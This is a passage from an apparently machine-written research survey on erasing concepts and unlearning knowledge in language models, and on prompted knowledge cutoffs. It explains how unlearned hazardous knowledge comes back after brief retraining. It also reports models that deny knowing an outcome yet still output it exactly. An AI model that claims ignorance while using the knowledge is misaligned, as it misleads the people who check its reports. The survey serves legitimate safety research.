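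Better methods cannot entirely avoid this trade-off. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to produce a vector that is independent of the concept, and another to rebuild the original activation from that vector and the concept's label. The paper proves that if both succeed perfectly, the first has removed the concept and nothing else, but the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. This assumption clearly fails for biology and medicine. When it fails, the information worth keeping reveals something about the concept, so no eraser can both preserve that information fully and hide the concept completely.

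There is also no test against every possible classifier. Obliviator's results cover only the classifiers its developers tried, all of which failed to detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues suspect that protecting against all of them without damage is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose, because the activations could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Switching off dictionary features

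A sparse autoencoder offers another way to choose what to remove. If feature $j$ has strength $f_j$ and direction $d_j$, we can switch it off by replacing the activation $x$ with

$$x - f_j\, d_j$$

Switching off a feature only changes activations in which that feature is active. In the pentagon example, projecting out the first feature damaged the other four. If the autoencoder recognises that only the second feature is active, then $f_1 = 0$ and switching off the first feature changes nothing. The method's weakness is that feature absorption can leave gaps in the autoencoder's list of features.

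*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) mentions several attempts to remove knowledge by switching off features, including *CRISP* (2025) and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Its own method, ARIA, uses the features only to detect the forbidden subject. A linear classifier uses how often and how strongly each feature is active, and if it detects the subject, the model's answer becomes "I don't know."

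They compared ARIA with methods that change the weights, including gradient ascent and RMU, which the next section explains. These are the results for Gemma-3-1B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and on the general exam MMLU:

| Method | Hazardous questions right | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| RMU | 25.7% | 33.4% |
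| ARIA | 0.0% | 34.5% |

The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because ARIA scores zero by declining to answer. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing, and both of the other methods had already brought the model close to that. The original model was only 7 points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. ARIA's real advantage here is on MMLU, where it lost 1.4 points and RMU lost 2.5.

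Another test used questions about invented authors and compared each altered model with one that had never read about them. Of all the methods, ARIA produced answers least like that model's, because a model without the knowledge often makes something up instead of declining. Some of the detector's false alarms came from features for a style of answer, such as opening with "The correct command", which was common in the cybersecurity data but has nothing to do with the subject. Li and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a detector trained directly on the activations, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder contributed.

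### What later layers can rebuild

The network that solved the four-point example has the same form as a transformer's MLP. After linear erasure, the next MLP could therefore compute the concept from what remains in the activations and write it back into the residual stream as an ordinary direction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how much of a concept comes back in later layers after being erased from an earlier one. They erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT and trained probes to detect it in the later layers. When they erased it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than usual. Less came back in another version of the experiment, where later probes were only 32.7% to 42.1% accurate after erasure from the second layer.

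Belrose and colleagues dealt with the problem by erasing the concept at every layer. They fitted the erasers in order, because each one changes the activations that the next layer receives. Removing part of speech raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions had no visible effect. For Pythia 6.9B, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 one gets by using only the frequency of each token. They conclude that the models rely heavily on part of speech, but these figures probably include damage to other information, because a word's part of speech correlates with much else about it and an older eraser raised the error even more.

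The eraser and the detector don't change the weights that store the knowledge, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. A developer could merge a linear eraser into the weights, since the layer's next step is also a matrix multiplication. That would make the eraser harder to remove, but it wouldn't change the layers that produce the concept, and brief retraining could presumably reconnect them.

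## Removing knowledge from the weights after training

A developer who publishes a model, or worries that someone will steal it, therefore needs to change the weights that store the knowledge. Unlearning algorithms do this by training the model further, usually with one loss term that makes it worse on the forget set and another that keeps it good on the retain set. This takes much less compute than training a new model without the forget set. Wybitul and colleagues trained their small transformer for 9,689 steps, and none of their unlearning runs lasted more than 100 steps.

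### What the algorithms minimise

Gradient ascent trains the model in reverse on the forget set while ordinary training continues on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Each term is an average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting.

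Because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, the algorithm can still lower its loss by pushing a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million. The push on the token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is strongest for tokens that the model no longer predicts, and a long training run wrecks the model. Wybitul and colleagues used a weighted version that multiplies each token's error by $p^\alpha$, which makes the push weaker as $p$ falls. They set $\alpha = 0.1$, so the push weakens slowly, and the weight is still 0.5 at a probability of one in a thousand.

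Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before unlearning. If $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to a text in the forget set, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it, the loss on that text is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of plain gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$, which is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the factor drops to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. A smaller $\beta$ makes the factor drop more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 the method becomes plain gradient ascent. Developers often add a retain term here too.

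Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's output and works on the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

For a text $x_f$ from the forget set, the first term pulls the activations towards a random direction $u$, scaled by a constant $c$. For a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the second term keeps them as they were under the original weights $\theta_0$. Wybitul and colleagues applied this at layer 7 and changed only the MLP weights in layers 5 to 7. The later layers then receive a meaningless vector whenever the subject is biology, but their weights are unchanged.

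All of these losses specify what the model's outputs or activations should be, but none requires the weights to lose information.

### Does entanglement make forgetting more expensive?

Researchers have long assumed that unlearning does more damage when the forget set and the retain set share a lot of structure inside the model. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by changing the model. Earlier studies changed the data or the algorithm, which may have other effects as well.

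Researchers trained six transformers with 254 million weights each on the same Wikipedia articles. For the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model, they used selective gradient masking, which lets biology articles update only a small set of weights. To check that the models differed, they averaged the final-layer activations over each text in a sample and measured how far apart the biology texts and the other texts were as groups. By all three measures they used, the separation grew with the amount of masking. Most of the growth came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups than to a series of even steps.

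Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the control, because the masking treated them just like the retain set. They also drifted away from the retain set, but only a quarter to a third as far. The team suspects they drifted because articles on these subjects contain some unlabelled biology.

The team then applied three unlearning methods to each model: weighted gradient ascent, RMU and weight divergence regularisation. The last, from Siddiqui and colleagues, trains on the retain set alone and rewards the model for moving its weights away from their original values, so knowledge of biology fades because no training maintains it. The team tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compared the damage at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how much less the methods damaged the most separated models than the model without masking.

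| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear order |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times less, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |

One exception on the retain set was the model with 20% masking, which did about as well under RMU as the well-separated models, although its biology was still heavily entangled. RMU did so little damage to any of the models, about a hundredth of what weight divergence did, that small chance differences could change their ranking.

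A fourfold difference under two such dissimilar methods is good evidence that something about the separated models makes unlearning easier. Wybitul and colleagues caution that the cause may not be entanglement alone, since changing the training procedure may have changed other properties too. Location is an obvious candidate, because masking gathers biology into a few weights. We can't tell from the experiment whether unlearning became easier because the activations were separated or because the knowledge was concentrated in fewer weights. The suite also seems to contain only one model at each level, because the five seeds vary the unlearning and not the original training. The team measured how hard it was to raise the error on biology, but didn't test how easily the knowledge could be recovered.

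### Close neighbours suffer most

The damage from unlearning is very uneven. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain why with a model so simple that we can follow every step. It predicts a number by taking the dot product of its weights $\theta$ with an input $x$. The gradient of its squared error on a forgotten example $x_f$ is a multiple of $x_f$, so every step of gradient ascent adds some multiple of $x_f$ to the weights. This changes the prediction for another example $x_q$ in proportion to $x_q \cdot x_f$. Compared with a model retrained without $x_f$, and apart from terms that vanish as the training set grows, the extra squared error on $x_q$ is on average proportional to

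$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

If the vectors have length one, a neighbour with a dot product of 0.9 gets 81 times as much extra error as an example with a dot product of 0.1.

They saw the same pattern in a real image classifier with 100 classes, after using gradient ascent to remove the influence of half the couch pictures in its training data. On the remaining couch pictures, its accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for a classifier retrained without the deleted pictures. Because couches were only one of 100 classes, this damage barely affected the average accuracy on all the remaining pictures, which was 98.6%, compared with 99.9% for the retrained classifier.

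Some unlearning methods train the model to give random answers on the forget set. Dolgova and Stich got better results by taking the answers from a small classifier trained only on retained pictures similar to the deleted ones. Accuracy on the retained couches stayed at 97.4%, and the procedure took about 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure that first raises the error on the forget set while protecting loosely related examples, and then limits the damage to closely related ones.

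Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can avoid the problem when concepts overlap. They studied models that generate images from text. For a concept such as "horse", they define $\kappa$ as the share of its region in activation space that also belongs to other concepts. If no prompt produces a horse with a probability above $\varepsilon$, they claim that the activations for other concepts must move by an average distance of at least

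$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the generated images can change as the activations move.

Averaged over five concepts, none of the 13 methods tested both suppressed more than 90% of direct requests for a concept and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. STEREO, the most aggressive method, preserved only 18% of the neighbours. SEOT, a gentler one, preserved 85%, but prompts that hinted at the forbidden concept, such as a jockey at a racetrack, still produced it 24.5% of the time. STEREO did more damage where the estimated overlap was higher. Removing castles, which had an overlap of 0.27, preserved 32% of their neighbours, while removing dogs, which had an overlap of 0.89, preserved 1.8%.

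The theorem probably proves less than the paper's title suggests. Two regions count as overlapping if their points are merely close together, but a sharp enough edit could in principle move one point without moving a nearby one. Overlap also can't be the whole explanation, since castles lost two thirds of their neighbours despite overlapping little. Still, the trade-off looks solid for existing methods, and the damage to medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia experiment suggests that language models have it too.

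### What one edit does to other facts

Editing is more precise than unlearning, but the formula for ROME shows that part of every edit also applies to other subjects. In the simplest case, the fraction that carries over to another subject is the dot product of that subject's key and the edited subject's key.

Later edits disturb earlier ones because their keys overlap, and the disturbances add up. Random unit-length keys in $m$ dimensions have an average squared dot product of $1/m$, and the signs of their dot products are random, so $N$ later edits of equal size disturb an earlier one by about $\sqrt{N/m}$ times the size of an edit. In an MLP with 4,096 intermediate units, 1,024 later edits would disturb the first by about half the size of an edit. Fewer edits would cause the same disturbance if their subjects were related, since the keys of related subjects presumably overlap more than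 random ones.

A ring is a particularly bad case. Suppose the keys for the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a flat circle and we edit what the model knows about Monday. Tuesday and Sunday then each receive 62% of the change. The other four days change in the opposite direction, Wednesday and Saturday by 22% each and Thursday and Friday by 90% each. An edit meant for one day therefore moves all seven along the same line and distorts the ring. Real keys have more than two dimensions, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

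In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), Nishi and colleagues observed this kind of distortion in a transformer they had trained on invented entities arranged in rings. Editing a single fact about one entity distorted the learned ring, and the model then got facts about other entities wrong. They call this representation shattering. It suggests that edited models sometimes fail on questions that seem unrelated to the edit because the edit distorted a shared shape they had used to answer those questions.

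### How the training text affects forgetting

The same facts can be easier or harder to remove depending on how a model learned them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained open language models on facts about invented people, changed only the wording of the texts, and then tried to remove some of the facts. They used gradient ascent and task vectors. For a task vector, one trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, giving weights $\theta_{\text{overfit}}$, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

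$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

Researchers measured the trade-off between forgetting and keeping facts with a score. A score of 0.5 means that the algorithm destroys the facts it should keep at the same rate as the facts it should forget.

Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own training text, but stayed near 0.5 in almost every case when the texts were paragraphs that mixed several facts about a person and only some of those facts had to be removed. The algorithms could not remove a person's birthplace without also removing their profession. They did better when everything in a paragraph had to be removed, or when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence.

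Facts were also harder to remove if the model had seen them in three wordings and the other facts in only one. Removal was easier if only the facts to be kept had three wordings, and it also improved overall when all the facts did. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that paraphrases lead the model to organise its knowledge better. However, the model may also have had more practice with facts it saw in three wordings, so repetition could explain part of the result.

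A developer could apply these findings by putting private and public details in separate sentences, without having to predict which deletions people will request. But the experiments covered only facts that a finished model learned in further training. Most of what a model knows comes from web pages and books that mix facts freely. If the results carry over to such text, removing individual facts should be very hard.

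### Why forgotten facts come back

Kodama and colleagues studied small networks whose weights show which logical clauses they detect, so they could check removal more directly than in a language model. They compared three ways of removing a clause: gradient ascent, task vectors, and distillation, in which a new network with random starting weights learns to imitate the old one on the other clauses. All three reduced detection of the clause to zero.

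The first column of numbers below gives the cosine distance between the weights before and after removal, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one. The other columns give the median number of retraining rounds a network needed to detect 80% of the cases again, with a limit of 60.

| Method | Distance from the old weights | Retrained on the removed clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
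|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (46% of networks) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (83% of networks) |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 17 | Not reached | Not reached |

Task vectors, like gradient ascent, left the encoding of the clause almost unchanged. The distilled networks had no such encoding, but when the clauses shared some of their variables, 6% of these networks recovered the missing clause from training on the other clauses.

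These times are based only on correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to answer "yes" to every input could appear to have recovered. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the weights moved back along their earlier path.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for similar signs in two language models with 6 and 7 billion weights. They compared each layer's activations before unlearning, after it and after brief retraining. One measure was the angle between the directions in which the activations varied most. Another, centred kernel alignment, compares two sets of activations $X$ and $Y$ for the same inputs, after subtracting their means:

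$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ means that we square every entry of the matrix, add the squares and take the square root. The result is 1 if the two sets have the same arrangement apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The team also estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight.

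With gentle settings, all these measures stayed close to their original values even when accuracy collapsed. Retraining on the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text restored the activations about equally well. Xu and colleagues explain this by noting that a small change near the output can drastically alter token probabilities without disturbing the layers below.

The table gives results for one of the models, Yi-6B, after 100 successive requests to forget academic abstracts or code, using gradient ascent without a retain term. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

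| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed to have lost everything but then recovered all of it. At the highest rate, it recovered nothing, but it had also lost the knowledge it was supposed to keep. No rate in the table produced the desired result, which is lasting forgetting of the forget set alone.

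Some of the retrained models ended up above the original accuracy on the forget set, so retraining must have taught them some of the text rather than only recovering what they already knew. The activation measurements are also limited, because they describe the broad arrangement of a layer. A model that had never seen the forget set might score close to 1 too, and Xu and colleagues had no such model for comparison. Their results show that gentle unlearning changes little inside the network, which fits the idea of suppression, but they don't show that the network still holds a particular abstract. Deeb and Roger's tests with independent facts, described at the start of the report, are better evidence that specific knowledge remains.

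### Filtering out what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think that unlearning damages other abilities and is easy to reverse for the same reason. To make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", a model can forget the fact, but it can also forget what "capital" means, or that an answer should follow "is". Retraining on other facts repairs these general abilities, which makes "Paris" likely again.

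The way training changes a weight matrix shows how this happens. For one token, the update is

$$\Delta W \propto g\, a^\top$$

where $a$ is the activation that enters the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. The cosine similarity between the updates for two facts is therefore the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their gradients. If these are 0.95 and 0.9, the updates have a similarity of about 0.86, and pushing one fact down pushes the other down nearly as hard. For the capitals of France and Spain, Sondej and Yang measured a similarity of 0.84.

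Their method removes the shared part before it calculates the update. It collects the activations and gradients that the forget set produces at each MLP and finds their mean and the directions in which they vary most. It then projects the mean and 24 directions out of the activations, and the mean and 36 directions out of the gradients. What remains should be specific to individual facts. They tried blocking the affected weights instead, but superposition hindered this, because relevant and irrelevant features share coordinates.

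The choice of loss also mattered. Lowering the score of the right answer kept the model from producing it, but the model could still pick it out in a multiple-choice test. Sondej and Yang therefore used a loss that makes the MLPs' outputs on the forget set perpendicular to their original outputs. This loss affected both the model's ability to produce the answer and its ability to pick it out.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. After unlearning, they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The remaining drop in accuracy was more than 30 times as large as with the best older method. The method took less than 3 seconds per fact on one graphics processor.

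Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so that ratio of 30 means the older method's lasting effect was at most about 3 points, and a ratio to such a small number is unstable. The abstract of the conference version of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* still gives 30 for biology but only 6 for computer security. The paper also reports 30 times less damage to general performance, but this mostly reflects when the experimenters stopped each run. They ended their own runs once the error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% and allowed the older methods 3%. The looser limit helped the older methods, which lowered accuracy by at most 1 point when held to 0.1%.

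The 0.1% limit comes from 50 unlearning runs. Retraining restored whatever the model forgot after its general error had risen by 0.1%, but nothing it forgot before that. If this holds more widely, it explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed a rise of 5%, recovered nearly everything. However, Sondej and Yang found the limit by trial and error in the same runs. They also retrained only on facts other than the ones they tested, so they didn't measure how fast the model would relearn a fact from a text that states it.

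### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

If the old weights are the problem, one can discard them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing that a model's outputs reveal little about how hard it would be to restore its knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a data-filtered model of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the data-filtered one on texts in both languages, until their outputs hardly differed.

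No unlearning algorithm that works on outputs could do better than this. Yet when the team retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the data-filtered one. The team also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the data-filtered model in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the data-filtered model. The two imitating models behaved almost identically before retraining and differed only in their starting weights. A second experiment, in which the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division, had the same result.

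Developers who need unlearning don't have a data-filtered model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed the unwanted ability with gradient ascent, RMU or a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible, and then trained a new network to imitate the result. The new networks regained the missing ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the data-filtered model. The suppressed knowledge was still in the teacher's weights but barely affected its outputs, so the new network had little of it to copy.

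This also means that the student can copy any unwanted knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs. On arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a poor teacher. It still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The teacher produced by the uncertainty method got 1.3% and 80% right. The RMU teacher's student resisted retraining less well than the other students, though better than its teacher.

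The main drawback is the cost of training a whole new network. Lee and colleagues reduce it by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it. They shrink its weights, add random noise $N$ and then train the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the weights don't change, and at $\alpha = 1$ none of the old weights are left. At values in between, repairing the model takes less computation than at $\alpha = 1$, but more of the old knowledge remains. At its strongest setting, the method was as hard to reverse as perfect data filtering and used 60–80% of the computation needed to train a filtered model from scratch.

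For a large model, 60% of the original training is still very expensive. The saving in labels may matter more, since filtering requires a decision about every document in the training data, while this method needed labels for only 0.01% of them. The small models of English and arithmetic also had an unusually clear boundary between what to keep and what to remove, but the team reports that the method made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP too, where the boundary is less clear. The method is probably cheapest for developers who already distil their large models into smaller ones to save running costs. They could apply unlearning before distilling at little extra cost, although the large model would still contain the suppressed knowledge.

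## Telling a model to ignore what it knows

All the methods so far change a model's weights or its activations. Most people who use a commercial model have access to neither, so they can only restrict it with an instruction in the prompt. Researchers who test forecasting with questions about past events often tell the model to answer as if its knowledge ended on some earlier date. They call this a prompted knowledge cutoff, whereas the model's real cutoff is the date its training data end.

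An instruction changes a model's activations but not its weights. Attention can carry information from the instruction to later positions and so change the inputs to the MLPs, but the keys and values that Geva and colleagues described in the MLPs stay the same. The inputs may change so much that the model never retrieves a fact, or the model may retrieve the fact and later layers may outweigh it. The fact remains in the weights in both cases, so an instruction can suppress knowledge but not remove it.

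For a forecasting test, a model would only need to suppress its knowledge of the outcome during a single prompt, but the suppression would have to be complete. The model would have to make the same forecast as if it didn't know the outcome, which is harder than not mentioning it.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions (470 elsewhere in the paper) from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus. About 200 were settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, in April 2024, and 276 after the latest, in January 2025. The team instructed the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models had probably learned the outcomes of the early questions and had to ignore them, which the team calls simulated ignorance.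 They could not know the outcomes of the late questions, which is true ignorance. The team reasoned that if the instruction worked, the forecasts should be equally good on both sets.

They graded each forecast with the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. There was none, so its score was $0.04^2 = 0.0016$. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

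The instruction made the models' forecasts on early questions worse, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap between early and late questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that outcomes with heavy news coverage are harder to suppress, a guess based on the pattern across subjects.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made little difference once the instruction was in place. The three models trained specifically to reason had larger gaps than the other six, at 0.086 compared with 0.064 without written reasoning and 0.097 compared with 0.067 with it. Yet slightly more of their reasoning was free of references to anything after the stated date (98.8%, compared with 98.2%). Three models are too few to say much about reasoning models in general. More importantly, a reader checking for such references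 would have passed almost all the written reasoning from both groups.

In the ceasefire example, Gemini's reasoning suggested a starting estimate of 10–20%, but its final answer was 4%. It may have lowered its estimate because it knew the outcome, although one example isn't enough to establish that. Other leaks were explicit, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession.

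### Were the late questions harder?

The gap could also have arisen because the late questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at the predictions that people on Metaculus had made in the first two weeks of each question. These predictions had Brier scores of 0.232 on the early questions and 0.243 on the late ones, a difference of 0.011. They compare this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, but that figure seems to come from runs without the instruction. With the instruction, the models' average gap was about 0.07, still more than six times the human gap.

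However, the human scores don't account for how far ahead the model had to forecast. The instruction always gave the same date, so a model that obeyed it perfectly would have to forecast at most 15 months ahead on the early questions and more than two years ahead on the late ones. Its forecasts would probably get worse even if nothing leaked. The people on Metaculus didn't have this problem because they made their predictions soon after each question opened.

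Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions too recent to be covered by either model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 compared with 0.21), so general forecasting ability doesn't explain its advantage on the 2024 questions. Its training data may have included the outcomes of those questions, or only the events leading up to them, but the instruction ruled out using either.

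The comparison depends on the models' cutoffs, and the paper gives two for DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2024 in its list of models and January 2025 here. This matters little, since either date covers most of the quarter. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious doubt. It reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no published cutoff and that, in tests, the model's knowledge of financial facts ended in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as GPT-5's. Its knowledge of major news may have been better than its knowledge of share prices, and leaked knowledge is still the best explanation for its advantage, but the uncertain cutoff makes the experiment weaker evidence than it appears.

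### Facts, word meanings and consequences

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used three sets of questions to test which kinds of knowledge an instruction can suppress in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o.

| What the model must ignore | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A direct fact | Who is president of the United States? (as of 2022) | 82.5% |
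| A new meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? (as of 2010) | 70.0% |
| An event that affects the answer | In what year will Tokyo hold the Olympics? (as of 2018) | 19.2% |

In the last example, the right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that its usual answer depends on the pandemic. The 70% figure for word meanings is generous, because a definition only had to move closer to the older meaning to count as a success.

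Reasoning models did much better on the third set. Averaged over two wordings of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 71% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who included DeepSeek-R1 in the group with the larger gap, but the two tests require different things. A model that knows why the Games were late can still work out by reasoning what people expected in 2018. It is much harder to work out exactly how confident one would have been about a ceasefire if one hadn't known the outcome.

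### Recalling the rule before answering

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction by asking the model to write one sentence stating its cutoff, then one giving relevant facts and their years, before answering. The table shows how often models chose the right answer to questions like the one about the Olympics.

| Model | Instruction alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall sentences |
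|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

We can't compare these scores with Gao's, because Asai and colleagues offered four answer choices instead of two and dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff. On direct facts, the recall sentences raised Llama's score by about 12 points and GPT-4o's by about 10, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.

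The team also built a test from 900 historical events, such as wars and battles, whose dates Llama-3.3-70B knew. They asked the model whether each event had ever occurred, with the cutoff set at the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The recall sentences raised Llama's average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "no", so any prompt that made the model say "no" more often would also have raised the score. A fair test would include events from before the cutoff, which the model should still acknowledge.

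These gains are useful for someone who wants a chatbot to stay in period. They are weak evidence about forecasting, because the scores record only which answer the model chose, not whether the later knowledge influenced its confidence. Asai and colleagues caution that their prompts can't guarantee real forgetting.

### Denying knowledge while using it

Qian and colleagues separated what a model claims to know from what it gets right. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, including inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one task, the model had to predict a value by choosing from a list of options. Each option paired a possible value with a claim that the model already knew the outcome or a claim that it didn't. The team then repeated the question but told the model to assume that the date was the last day of the previous month.

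| Model | Claims to know, no date given | Claims to know, earlier date given | Accuracy, no date given | Accuracy, earlier date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

When told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of the next month, then "predicted" the exact figure, 55.51. When given an earlier date like this, it got 83% right for periods covered by its knowledge and 39% for later ones, against about 27% by chance, so most of its success can't have come from skill at prediction. For numerical facts, these figures leave out months in which repeating the previous month's value would have been enough.

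For three of the four models, the instruction therefore changed their claims but not their answers. This need not involve intent to deceive, since the model had to choose some value and the correct one may have received the highest score.

### Why the knowledge gets through

The experiments by Li and by Qian support one explanation, that knowledge can shape a judgement without appearing in what the model writes. Neither team examined the activations, so these behavioural tests don't show where in the network the knowledge enters or whether the instruction weakens it before it reaches the output.

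Another explanation is that a model must represent what it has been told to avoid. To ignore everything after 2022, it has to recognise which facts are from after 2022, and it may have to retrieve a fact to determine its date. This is plausible because the attention heads described at the start of the report extract "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. None of these studies tested the explanation, but one could do so by training probes to read the outcome from the middle layers, with and without the instruction, and then altering what the probes find to see whether the forecast changes.

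Asai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why step-by-step reasoning often did harm: it may lead the model to bring up later facts, which then influence the answer. Gao and colleagues propose that much training text is undated and that models have had no practice with instructions of this kind. These ideas are also untested.

If lack of practice is the problem, training might help. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, reject unlearning because the same fact may be permitted for one question and forbidden for another, depending on the date. They instead train a model with rewards, first for making no claims based on later knowledge and then for doing the task well. But the first reward doesn't directly penalise the model for using later knowledge without stating it. The second could even encourage this if it rewards correct answers about past events. Li and colleagues suspect that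 ordinary training of reasoning models already has this effect.

### Playing a writer from another century

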